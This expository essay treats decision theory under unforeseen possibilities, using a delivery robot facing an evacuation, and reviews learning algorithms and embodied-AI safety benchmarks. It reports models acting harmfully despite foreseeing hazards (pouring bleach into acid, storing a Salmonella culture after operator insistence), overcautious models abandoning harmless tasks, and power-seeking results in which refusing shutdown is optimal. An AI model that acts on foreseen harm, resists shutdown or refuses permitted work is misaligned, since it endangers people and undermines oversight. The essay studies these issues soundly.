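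One way to try to keep the engineer's two messages apart is extended Bayesianism, a rule proposed in *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021). Under this rule, the agent behaves as if it first spread its old probabilities over the finer list and then conditioned on the evidence. In the paper's example, a patient gives three diseases, A, B and C, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A doctor then explains that C has two variants and that tests have ruled one of them out. If the patient splits C evenly, each variant gets 1/8, and removing one leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the surviving variant. An uneven split would give different numbers, but A would still be twice as likely as B, because the tests rule out no part of either.

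The rule preserves a ratio only when the evidence leaves both old events intact. If the robot is told that an evacuation is under way, the news rules out part of "lift works" and part of "lift broken", so the ratio between them can change. With the "any day" figures, the probability that the lift works drops from 0.8 to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Other ways of splitting the old states would give almost any other number, and extended Bayesianism permits them all, so the rule gives the robot in the lobby very little guidance. Piermont calls evidence like this a paradigm shift and thinks it reasonable that the rule imposes so little, since nothing the agent previously believed bears on how to interpret the news.

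*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2016) uses Savage's framework but lets both the states and the outcomes vary with the context. In its example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island might not foresee a tsunami, or might foresee one without considering its direction. Six axioms imply that the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and that three rules connect the contexts. Events that survive a change in awareness keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism. Outcomes that survive keep their relative spacing in utility, so utilities of 10, 6 and 2 might become 21, 13 and 5. There are also always enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, whose probabilities never change.

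If the agent's awareness never changes, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's. So Savage's theory can still apply when a small world turns out to be too small, because the agent can replace that world with another and keep much of what it believed. But Dietrich takes each level of awareness as given, so somebody still has to specify the robot's new states before the theorem can connect them to the old ones.

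### An urn with a surprise in it

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people preserve the old ratios. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. The participants estimated the probability of each prize, for payments that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then emptied a second urn, which they had kept hidden, into the first. It held 15 balls, worth either 15 or 375 tokens each depending on the session. The participants then gave new estimates.

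The extra balls reduce the true proportions from 40 and 60 percent to 32 and 48 percent but keep their ratio at two to three. On average, participants lowered both estimates and kept the ratio between them roughly constant. Becker and colleagues rejected reverse Bayesianism in only one of four groups, and even there the average change was tiny. However, only about a fifth of the participants kept exactly the same ratio. Most of the others changed it slightly, and outside that one group their changes had no consistent direction.

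The participants' two estimates did not have to add up to 100 percent, so they could leave something over for prizes they hadn't seen, but very few did. Even in the half of the sessions that began with a warning that new kinds of ball might be added at any point, 182 of the 193 participants left nothing over before the surprise. People can therefore behave as if their list were complete even when they have been told that it may not be.

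Participants did better when asked directly about the chance of something new. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) also describes a second experiment, in which 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns and estimated the chance of "any other" colour after every draw. Their expectations of something new fell as they sampled, but about a third still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws. They again showed no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism, but they made another mistake. Once they had seen a new colour, they gave it more probability than they had previously given all unseen colours together.

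These experiments favour the rule because the old balls stay in the urn, so the old ratio remains correct. They also can't easily distinguish a careful reverse Bayesian from someone who is slow to reconsider. In *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, Becker (2023) gives this as the reason for a follow-up with 241 participants, who knew that the contents of the urn might change completely after a certain number of draws. According to *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), people who face a possible change of regime eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. An evacuation resembles the first urn if the lift is as reliable afterwards as it was before. If a fire has damaged the building, the robot's old odds may be worthless.

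### Menus after the event

The menu theories assume that the agent correctly learns which subjective state has arrived before it picks from its menu, and they do not explain how. If the wary robot recognises its nameless state, which has a weight of 0.01, when the crowd appears, the menu of all three options is worth 9.108, as before. But suppose it goes on checking only whether the lift works, which it does in 80 percent of the nameless cases. It will then take the lift or the stairs into the evacuation, and the menu is worth only

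$$0.792 \times 10 + 0.198 \times 6 - 0.01 \times (0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 20) = 8.668.$$

The option to wait adds nothing in this case, and whatever the robot gave up to keep it was wasted.

After the event, an engineer could infer a new set of subjective states from the robot's new ranking of menus, but neither Kreps's theory nor that of Dekel and colleagues has a rule connecting the new set to the old one. Reverse Bayesianism preserves the relative odds of the old states, but those odds can't be inferred from choices among menus, so it couldn't make the connection without further information.

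Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, supply part of what is missing. They also infer the possibilities an agent considers from its choices, but they look at how those choices change when the agent receives information. In their model, unlike in Kreps's, the agent's tastes are fixed and its uncertainty concerns the outside world.

In one example, an investor holds shares in a firm that will pay a dividend of \$4, \$2 or \$1 and then close. She will pay for an option that pays off only if the dividend is \$4, so she must think \$4 possible. After a report of low interim profits, she will pay at most \$1 for a share. The analyst knows that profits can be low because the firm is expanding, and that expansion leads to the \$4 dividend. No probability of expansion explains both choices, since zero would make the option worthless and anything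 higher would make the share worth more than \$1. The investor apparently treats low profits as bad news and has not connected them with growth.

In the simpler of their two models, each of the agent's contingencies $i$ covers several of the analyst's states, with weights $p_i(\omega)$. After news $E$, the agent keeps only the contingencies that satisfy

$$\sum_{\omega \in E} p_i(\omega) \ge \alpha_i,$$

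where $\alpha_i$ is a threshold, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot's "lift works" consists of 99 percent ordinary trips and 1 percent evacuations, and that the lobby is crowded during evacuations and whenever the lift is broken. With a threshold of one half, news of a crowd eliminates "lift works". The robot concludes that the lift is broken and takes the stairs into the evacuation. Minardi and Savochkin call this an exclusion error, because the agent rules out a state that the news allows.

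This is a plausible account of how a system with coarse categories misreads a warning, but under it the robot can't acquire a better category. Minardi and Savochkin assume that information never surprises the agent into revising its plans, and they deliberately leave out the discovery of new possibilities.

### Abandoning a refuted model

*Unintended Consequences* (March 2026) replaces the agent's list of states with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. The agent acts on the models it currently believes in, observes some of the results and updates by Bayes's rule if at least one of those models could have produced them. If none could, the agent switches to a fallback given by a conditional probability system, which specifies what the agent would believe after any observation, including one to which it had given probability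 zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. His model omits the possibility of people breeding snakes. In that model, the bounty eliminates the snakes and yields a utility of −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing. But people do breed snakes, some escape, and the utility is −5. No model the governor believes in allows that outcome, so he switches to one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

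Beliefs and an action form a steady state if the action is optimal given the beliefs and its results never change those beliefs. The governor reaches one after correcting his mistake, but an agent can also reach one while still mistaken. In the paper's example, a tribe prays every morning because it believes the sun would not otherwise rise. The sun always rises, and the tribe never skips a prayer to see what would happen. Similarly, a robot that never waits outside can keep a false belief about waiting.

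If the world has no randomness and the agent's system of beliefs includes the true model from the start, its behaviour always settles into a steady state. With randomness it may never settle. Suppose an agent has two models of two actions. Each model gives one action a 75 percent chance of success and the other 50 percent, and the models disagree about which is which. In fact, both actions succeed half the time. Whichever action the agent takes, a success rate of one half is evidence that the other is better, so the agent keeps switching forever. No result is impossible under either model, so the agent never has to abandon them.

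The robot's difficulty is having a model to fall back on. A reading of −50 on a day when the lift works would refute its current model, but it can switch to one that includes an evacuation only if that model is already in its conditional probability system. The paper treats these fallback beliefs as the analyst's description of what the agent would do, not as beliefs the agent consciously holds. This avoids the contradiction of an agent that has already thought of something unforeseen. But an engineer who wants to build the agent has to write the fallback or find another way to produce it.

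The paper also considers an agent that suspects its current models are incomplete. Such an agent assigns each action $a$ a chance $\xi(a)$ of producing something inexplicable, and assigns the discovery itself a value $v^*$. The value of an action is then

$$\xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a)) \times (\text{its value if nothing inexplicable happens}).$$

In Karni and Vierø's theory, the corresponding number measures how good or bad an unknown outcome would be. Here $v^*$ also includes the benefit of what the agent would learn for later decisions. Suppose $v^*$ is 20 and the only action that could produce a surprise is waiting outside, which the robot has never tried and which would produce one with probability 0.3. Ignoring later trips, waiting is worth $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 2 = 7.4$. The robot still takes the lift, which is worth 8, but if it knows the lift is broken, it will try waiting instead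 of taking the stairs, which are worth 6. A steady state now also requires that the agent's estimate of the chance of surprise stays the same.

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends Vierø's work with Karni to many periods, so new branches can appear anywhere in the tree of future events. The agent can't write a complete plan because it can't yet describe some of the consequences or know how much it will value them. Instead, it estimates its future utility and revises the estimates after each discovery. Vierø's axioms make its plans consistent looking forward but not looking back. If an evacuation on Tuesday leads the robot to drop the route it had planned for the week, it can still hold that the plan was right given what it was aware of on Monday. A robot that had committed to the plan on Monday could not make the change, and *Open-minded updatelessness* raises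 the same concern about advanced AI systems that commit to a strategy before discovering a consideration that would have changed it.

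## What learning algorithms do when their model of the world is incomplete

Savage and Kreps both start with an agent that already has preferences and derive states and utilities from them. The robot's designers have the opposite task, because the robot has no preferences until they give it some.

Suppose the designers want the robot to give up as much as 0.2 to keep "wait" on its menu. They could program in either a third state or a simple rule that has the same effect. Applying Kreps's theorem to the finished robot would produce a third state in both cases, but only after the designers had chosen 0.2. The theorem gives them no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.02 or 2. Savage's axioms likewise don't determine the probability of an evacuation.

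This permissiveness is useful to economists, whose theory should cover people with different preferences, but a designer has to choose one robot. The axioms can help with debugging, because a robot that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A is faulty whatever its purpose. But most bad robots choose consistently, so checking the axioms won't catch them.

Designers seldom write out preferences by hand. They specify an algorithm that produces preferences from experience, so the main question is how the algorithm deals with things its model leaves out.

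### Exploring for missing actions

The usual model of a learning robot is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. Traditionally the learner knows every state and action. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, let the learner be unaware of some states and actions, and concentrated on the unknown actions. They thought missing states were a smaller problem, because a learner that arrives in a new state can use standard methods to find out what its known actions do there. That is reasonable for a video game, which is one of their examples, but less so for a robot that might be destroyed during its first evacuation, before it can learn what its actions do.

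Their learner suspects that it lacks some actions, and it has a special action, "explore", that may reveal one. The discovery probability $D(j,t)$ is the chance that the $t$-th exploration succeeds, given that $j$ actions remain undiscovered and the earlier explorations all failed. How this probability changes with $t$ depends on the kind of search. It rises for somebody feeling for the power button on a new phone, since each spot they rule out leaves fewer to try, but falls for a mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof.

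Say the robot's missing action is to call a member of staff, and $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The probability that $t$ explorations all fail is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)},$$

which is always above one half. However long the robot explores, it will probably never find the action, even if it knows that exactly one is missing and how much reward it would bring. If instead $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)$, the probability of failure is $1/(t+1)$, and 99 explorations give a 99 percent chance of success.

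Halpern and colleagues prove that the sum of $D(1,t)$ over all $t$ determines whether an algorithm can learn to earn near-optimal rewards. If the sum is finite, and no single exploration is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee such rewards. If it is infinite, their algorithm URMAX can learn to earn them. URMAX can do so in polynomial time if the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of explorations, but it needs exponential time if the sum grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm.

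URMAX explores in each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities $D$ reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is a bound on the number of states and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure, and then stops exploring there for good. With ten states and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 669 explorations per state if each has a 1 percent chance of success, and about 1,220 if the chance is $1/(t+1)$. But the designers must supply $D$, which means estimating how hard it is to find an action they have not thought of. The result is most useful as a warning because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, human engineers have to design the actions themselves if discovery would take exponential time.

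The guarantee also concerns average reward over a long run, which makes it a poor fit for an evacuation. URMAX learns what an action does by performing it, and it favours rarely tried actions by treating them as if they earned the maximum reward. The proof requires at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$ trials of each action in each state, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon$ is the accuracy and $T$ is the time a policy needs to show its average reward. If there are two states, an ordinary day and an evacuation, and 50 is added to the robot's payoffs so that none is negative, then with $T = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$ the robot would have to ride the lift during an evacuation at least $480^3$ times, or about 110 million. A practical version would need far fewer rides, but the robot would still have to ride the lift during an evacuation to learn what happens.

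Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, used the method to teach a simulated humanoid with 20 joints to walk from the centre of an arena to its edge, five metres away. An action was a sequence of up to four poses. At the finer of two settings, each of six leg joints had three possible positions, which gave $(3^6)^4$, or about 282 billion, four-pose actions. The robot became aware of an action by identifying it as useful, meaning that it moved the robot without making it fall. These are the results of three trials of 24 hours each:

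| Search | Potential actions | Useful actions found | Best average reward (metres per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, coarse setting | 16.8 million | 131 | 0.043 |
| Brute force, fine setting | 282 billion | 89 | 0.068 |
| With an expert's hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 0.084 |

The robot found more than 15 ways of walking to the edge without falling. The fastest, a backward gait, reached 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the record for that model of robot. A simpler method that repeated single useful actions found one gait, at 0.0058 metres per second. The expert's hints included a way to stand up and the tip that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The hints seem to have more than made up for a search space 23 times as large, though one trial of each kind is weak evidence. With bad hints, the robot did worse than it did with brute force.

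The backward gait surprised Rong and colleagues, but it was still made up of joint positions they had defined, and the robot could recognise it as useful because they had given it a criterion for usefulness. A robot with no concept of an evacuation has no such criterion for judging what is useful in one.

### Assuming the worst of several models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner with a set of world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history and action. The learner updates the models' probabilities by Bayes's rule and selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a number $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

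Suppose the robot sees a crowd in the lobby and has three models of what this means:

| Model | Probability | Lift | Stairs | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crowd means nothing | 0.90 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| The lift is unreliable today | 0.08 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| It is dangerous inside | 0.02 | −50 | −20 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.85$ only the first model counts, and the robot takes the lift. At 0.95 the second model counts too, and the robot takes the stairs because their worst value is 6, while the lift's is 5. At 0.99 all three models count, and the robot waits. A robot that maximized expected utility with the same beliefs would take the lift, which is worth 6.6 on average.

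Such a learner would be reluctant to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the learner draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor choose if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible on their scale of rewards. In the limit, the chance that it asks for help falls to zero, and its policy does at least as well as the mentor's and sometimes better. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, which earn 1 and 1/2. The learner ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

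The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a computer could recognise, within certain limits of time and memory, from the record of observations and actions. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the learner never makes $E$ happen for the first time. Only the mentor can. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a variant of the truth, $\mu_E$, that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives no reward ever again. Until $E$ happens the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability, which is the constant $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep $\mu_E$ among the models that count, any action that triggers $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the learner does something else or asks the mentor.

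The designers never have to describe $E$, or even think of it. For the robot, $E$ could be "entering the lift while people are leaving the building in a hurry". None of the theories of preference offers a designer that much protection, but it can require extreme pessimism. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$. If that is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999999, and a robot that pessimistic would object to almost everything. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period under the mentor's control, which would raise the probability of the true model and so reduce the pessimism required. The theorem also doesn't distinguish welcome novelties from unwelcome ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave the first ride in a new lift to its mentor.

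The theorem depends on the assumption that the learner's set of models contains both the truth and its variant $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter meet this assumption by including every world-model that a computer could run within the limits they set. The learner's possibilities then include the evacuation from the start, although nobody specifically added it. This is close to the single all-inclusive world that Savage abandoned in favour of small ones, and Cohen and Hutter concede that the calculations are feasible only when the set of models is very simple. A set that simple may contain only models of the lift. If the robot's sensors also report only on the lift, its record can't show that people are leaving, and the theorem doesn't apply to the evacuation.

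### How long the list should be

There should be a list of states that a robot can use, longer than two states but shorter than a list of every computable world. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), Dominitz and Manski consider intelligence to enter decision theory through the choice of that list. The theory requires the decision maker to specify the states in advance, and research on it treats this choice as entirely subjective.

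A list of states that is too short can cause errors at the first step in most theories of choice, which is to discard dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In the robot's two listed states, taking the stairs yields 6 and waiting yields 2, so the robot discards waiting before it considers any probabilities, and a cautious rule at the next step can't restore it. The following table applies two cautious rules to three lists. One rule picks the action with the best worst case. The other minimizes the maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action in a given state.

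| List of states | Dominated | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift works, lift broken | Wait | Stairs | Stairs |
| The same, plus an evacuation | None | Wait | Wait |
| All 216 states built from acts and payoffs | None | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

The last row shows the opposite error, a list that includes every combination of payoffs. Any action might then yield −50 or fall 60 short of the best, so neither rule can distinguish between actions. Dominitz and Manski call the first error "incredible certitude" and describe those who make the second as nihilists. They suggest that intelligence is a general ability to specify a realistic list between these extremes. They exclude speed of calculation, since nobody thinks a pocket calculator is more intelligent than its owner. They admit that their definition only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic".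 Probabilities can't determine which list is realistic either, because adding a state lowers the probability of the old ones by arithmetic alone.

Dominitz and Manski's doubts about AI come from how it handles missing data. Suppose the robot's log has no result for 5 percent of its lift trips, perhaps because nobody keeps records while a building is emptying, and 80 percent of the recorded trips succeeded. The true success rate could be anything from $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$, if all the unrecorded trips failed, to $0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81$, if they all succeeded. A longer log with the same share of missing results would not narrow the range. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, which here would give exactly 0.8. Dominitz and Manski found no published machine-learning work that reports a range instead, and they expect systems built on the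 current approach to do no better than people at this kind of problem. Their criticism of how engineers prepare data is fair, but they reviewed methods and did not test whether a model can propose a state that its users have missed.

### Language models that write their own list

A language model can describe an evacuation even if no designer has listed one. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that uses this ability to write, in effect, a new small world for each problem. Given a written description of a situation and a question about it, a language model proposes which variables might matter and how they depend on one another, and writes a short probabilistic program containing them. Ordinary Bayesian inference on the program then answers the question.

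They compared its answers with people's judgments about stories involving tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. For the third experiment, they asked people for new observations that would change their predictions and added these to the stories, so the system had to include variables that nobody had planned for. Across the experiments, it matched human judgments better than a language model that answered directly, with or without reasoning step by step first.

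If somebody told the robot that people were streaming out of the lobby, a system like this could add an evacuation to its list and give it a probability, which none of the representation theorems provides. But its agreement with people's guesses about canoe races is weak evidence that its probabilities for rare hazards are accurate. And in these experiments a person always mentioned the new consideration first.

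Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, doubt that current agents would look for a missing variable on their own. They argue that an agent's uncertainty estimates cover only the variables it already represents, so a confident agent may just be well calibrated about an incomplete picture of its task. They classified existing designs but did not measure how agents behave. They found that no design fully supports handling unknown unknowns, and that only designs in which the user and the system clarify the task together support it even partially.

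### Hazards in plain view

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, did measure it. They gave twelve models that process both images and text control of a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes. In each scene, carrying out the instruction would cause harm, and the only safe response was not to do it. For example, the instruction might be to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. Separately, they showed each model the same scenes and instructions and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be a safety risk. These are percentages for five of the models and for all twelve together:

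| Model | Calls it risky when asked | Refuses for safety when acting | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5 | 8.4 | 69.6 |
| All twelve | 87.3 | 27.3 | 37.4 |

In the remaining episodes the model neither refused for safety nor caused harm, usually because it couldn't do the task. When only the image revealed the hazard, the models caused harm in 49.7 percent of episodes, compared with 25.2 percent when the original instruction stated it. In 48.7 percent of the 1,224 harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. By Steele and Stefánsson's criterion, many of these models may have been unaware of the danger while they acted, although they could recognise it when asked. The delivery robot had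 the same problem when its language model had information about fire drills that its route planner lacked, but here a single model does both jobs.

The gap between the first two columns probably overstates this. Chang and colleagues asked about risk only for hazardous instructions, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 percent. The models also wrote their brief comments after choosing their actions and may have considered a hazard without mentioning it. Still, lack of an opportunity to think is not the explanation, because in a separate comparison, asking the models to reason before acting left the rate of harm almost unchanged, at 41.0 percent with reasoning and 39.5 percent without.

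Chang and colleagues' reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings helped more. It raised refusals from 27.3 to 36.6 percent and lowered harm from 37.4 to 30.4 percent. The models' instructions already said that everything in the images was real, so the reminder added little information, like the uninformative remark that Dekel and colleagues proposed as a test. However, the models may also have taken the reminder as a hint about what the operator wanted.

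*SafetyALFRED* (2026) also compares answering questions with acting, but its agent can remove the hazard and carry on. Its prompt includes a worked example with a hazard from a different category, so the model is warned that it may meet hazards but not told which kind. This makes it more like the wary robot than one that suspects nothing.

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) found that many failures had little to do with unawareness. He gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in settings that ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The models received the same information about the hazard in every setting. The 11,480 episodes included harmless versions of the tasks. On the hazardous versions, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the arm. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek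 V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 percent, while the three closed models showed no measurable change.

In 73 percent of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. When the models acted step by step and saw the results, they had flagged the hazard in 55 percent of unsafe episodes and never mentioned it in another 32 percent. DeepSeek's model once reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway and mentioned the gas in its report. A longer list of states would not have helped, because the model had already foreseen the gas. In Savage's terms, it behaved as if following the instruction was worth more than avoiding the gas.

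Alt's results also cast doubt on using uninformative remarks to test language models for unawareness. When a model declined a task, a scripted operator replied with reassurance or insistence that added no information about the hazard. These replies changed the outcome in 10 percent of these cases in chat and 22 percent when the model acted step by step. In one task, DeepSeek's model found a Salmonella culture in the records, refused to put it in the reagent fridge, and then complied after the operator's first reply. The model had already foreseen the problem, so an uninformative remark can change a language model's choice for reasons other than unawareness.

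Some models were too cautious. When they acted step by step, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20 and 28 percent of the harmless tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. Problems with the simulator explain some of these failures, since 37 percent of the unfinished harmless tasks across all six models followed a failed movement. Even so, none of the six balanced safety and task completion well, because each either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

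Neither benchmark can show whether a model would identify a hazard that nobody had listed, because researchers had to list every hazard to score it. Chang and colleagues began with 57 kinds of hazard from safety standards and insurance surveys, and kept the 17 that a robot arm could cause and their simulator could show. If a model refused to act because it detected a real danger that the researchers had missed in a scene they had classed as harmless, the refusal would count as a mistake. Alt acknowledges that some caution in the harmless tasks is defensible, since realistic scenes are rarely free of hazards.

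## Whether keeping options open protects a deployed system

Since nobody can list every hazard, designers might instead build a robot that keeps its options open, and hope that one of them will help when something unlisted happens. Kreps treated a preference for flexibility as evidence about what an agent allows for, whereas designers would be giving it to the robot as an instruction. The robot would avoid the lift because a lift is hard to leave in a hurry, even if nobody had thought of evacuations.

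### Rewards for staying flexible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to do other things later. The designers choose a set of possible future tasks and give each task $i$ a probability $F(i)$. If $V_i^*(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve on task $i$ from situation $s$, the basic version of the bonus is proportional to

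$$\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s) \;=\; \sum_i \max_{\pi}\,F(i)\,V_i^{\pi}(s),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the policies the agent could follow from $s$. This has the same form as Kreps's value of a menu, which adds up the best available utility in each subjective state. The policies correspond to the menu and the tasks to the subjective states. But only the formulas are alike, because here the designers pick the tasks instead of inferring them from an agent's choices.

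Suppose the designers estimate how well the robot could do at each of three tasks after its first step:

| Position after first step | Reach the third floor | Return to the depot | Meet someone at the entrance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lift | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| On the stairs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Outside | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

None of the tasks involves an evacuation. If the robot adds $\beta$ times the average to its original scores of 8, 6 and 2, it takes the lift when $\beta$ is below 1, takes the stairs between 1 and 4/3, and waits outside above 4/3. A large enough bonus would therefore have kept it safe in the evacuation. But the calculation is the same every morning, so a robot with $\beta = 1.5$ never delivers anything. To avoid this, the designers would have to make the bonus grow when something looks wrong, which would again require them to list what "wrong" might look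 like.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve. For an action $a$ the agent receives

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could still earn on an auxiliary goal $i$ after taking $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If waiting outside counts as doing nothing, the lift changes the three entries in the table by 2, 9 and 8, a total of 19 out of 24. The stairs change them by 11. The robot then gives up the lift when $\lambda$ exceeds 6 and gives up the stairs too at about 8.7.

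Turner and colleagues found that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random. This is encouraging for designers who don't know what they have left out, because random goals contain no information about what the designers want. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve others.

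The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. The robot is penalized as much for the advantage the lift gives it in reaching the third floor as it would be for an equal loss. Kreps's agent, by contrast, never prefers a smaller menu. The penalty covers gains because an agent can often achieve more by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In the grid world that tested this case, the agent did not disable the switch.

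### Options taken from people

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to worry about any bonus for flexibility. It defines an agent's power in a situation as the best the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Apart from rescaling and the removal of the current reward, this is the same as the basic future-task bonus, so a designer who adds the bonus is rewarding the agent for gaining power in this sense.

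The paper also proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open even without a bonus for flexibility. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the robot can accept a shutdown and stay off, or refuse it and end up in one of three other situations. Being off comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes, and one of the other three comes first in the remaining 18, so refusing is optimal for three-quarters of the rankings. The theorem is about optimal behaviour, and designers do not choose rewards at random, so it doesn't show that a particular trained robot will resist shutdown. But adding a bonus for flexibility would deliberately give the robot an incentive to do so.

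An agent may keep its own options open by taking options away from other people. In a building with one lift, the robot could keep every route open by holding the doors on the ground floor while it waits. This would increase its bonus but force the residents to climb the stairs.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with part of this problem. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. Sushi that has been eaten can't be used in any future task, so an agent that values future tasks has a reason to take it off the belt. They therefore count a task only as far as the agent could also have achieved it by default, for example after doing nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. It would also remove the robot's reason to hold the lift, because by default the lift would have left when somebody called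 it. But if the robot held the lift for some other reason, such as finishing its delivery sooner, the bonus would not reflect what the residents had lost.

One reply is that the options should belong to the person who oversees the system. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a robot proposes an action whose utility to a person, $u$, is unknown to the robot. The person can allow the action or switch the robot off, which is worth 0. If the person knows $u$ and chooses well, deferring to them is worth

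$$E[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[u],\,0).$$

As in Kreps's formula, the maximum is inside the average, but now the person makes the later choice.

Suppose the delivery robot faces an evacuation with probability 0.01 and an operator can see the lobby. Riding the lift without asking is worth $0.99 \times 8 - 0.01 \times 50 = 7.42$. If the operator can veto the ride and leave the robot outside, the value rises to 7.92. The robot gains this 0.5 even if it doesn't know why the operator refused. However, a robot that is certain the lift is worth 8 expects no gain from asking, so the designers cannot rely on an unaware robot to seek supervision. They have to require it or give the robot some other reason to defer, as Cohen and Hutter did with their mentor.

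In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare a reward function to a contract that cannot cover everything. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, it matters who has the right to decide, and the comparison suggests giving that right to the overseer. But they put more weight on the law and customs that supply a contract's missing terms. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out such implied terms. These systems would depend less on an overseer, who may be slow to answer, as Waymo's remote staff were when its cars contacted them during a power cut in San Francisco.

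### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had given its robotaxis an option much like the robot's call to its operator. A car that is unsure how to proceed can contact a remote assistant. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) explains that the assistant recommends the safest action rather than taking over the driving, and that the car typically follows the advice. The blackout tests the idea of relying on an option that belongs partly to an overseer, though it doesn't test the formulas above.

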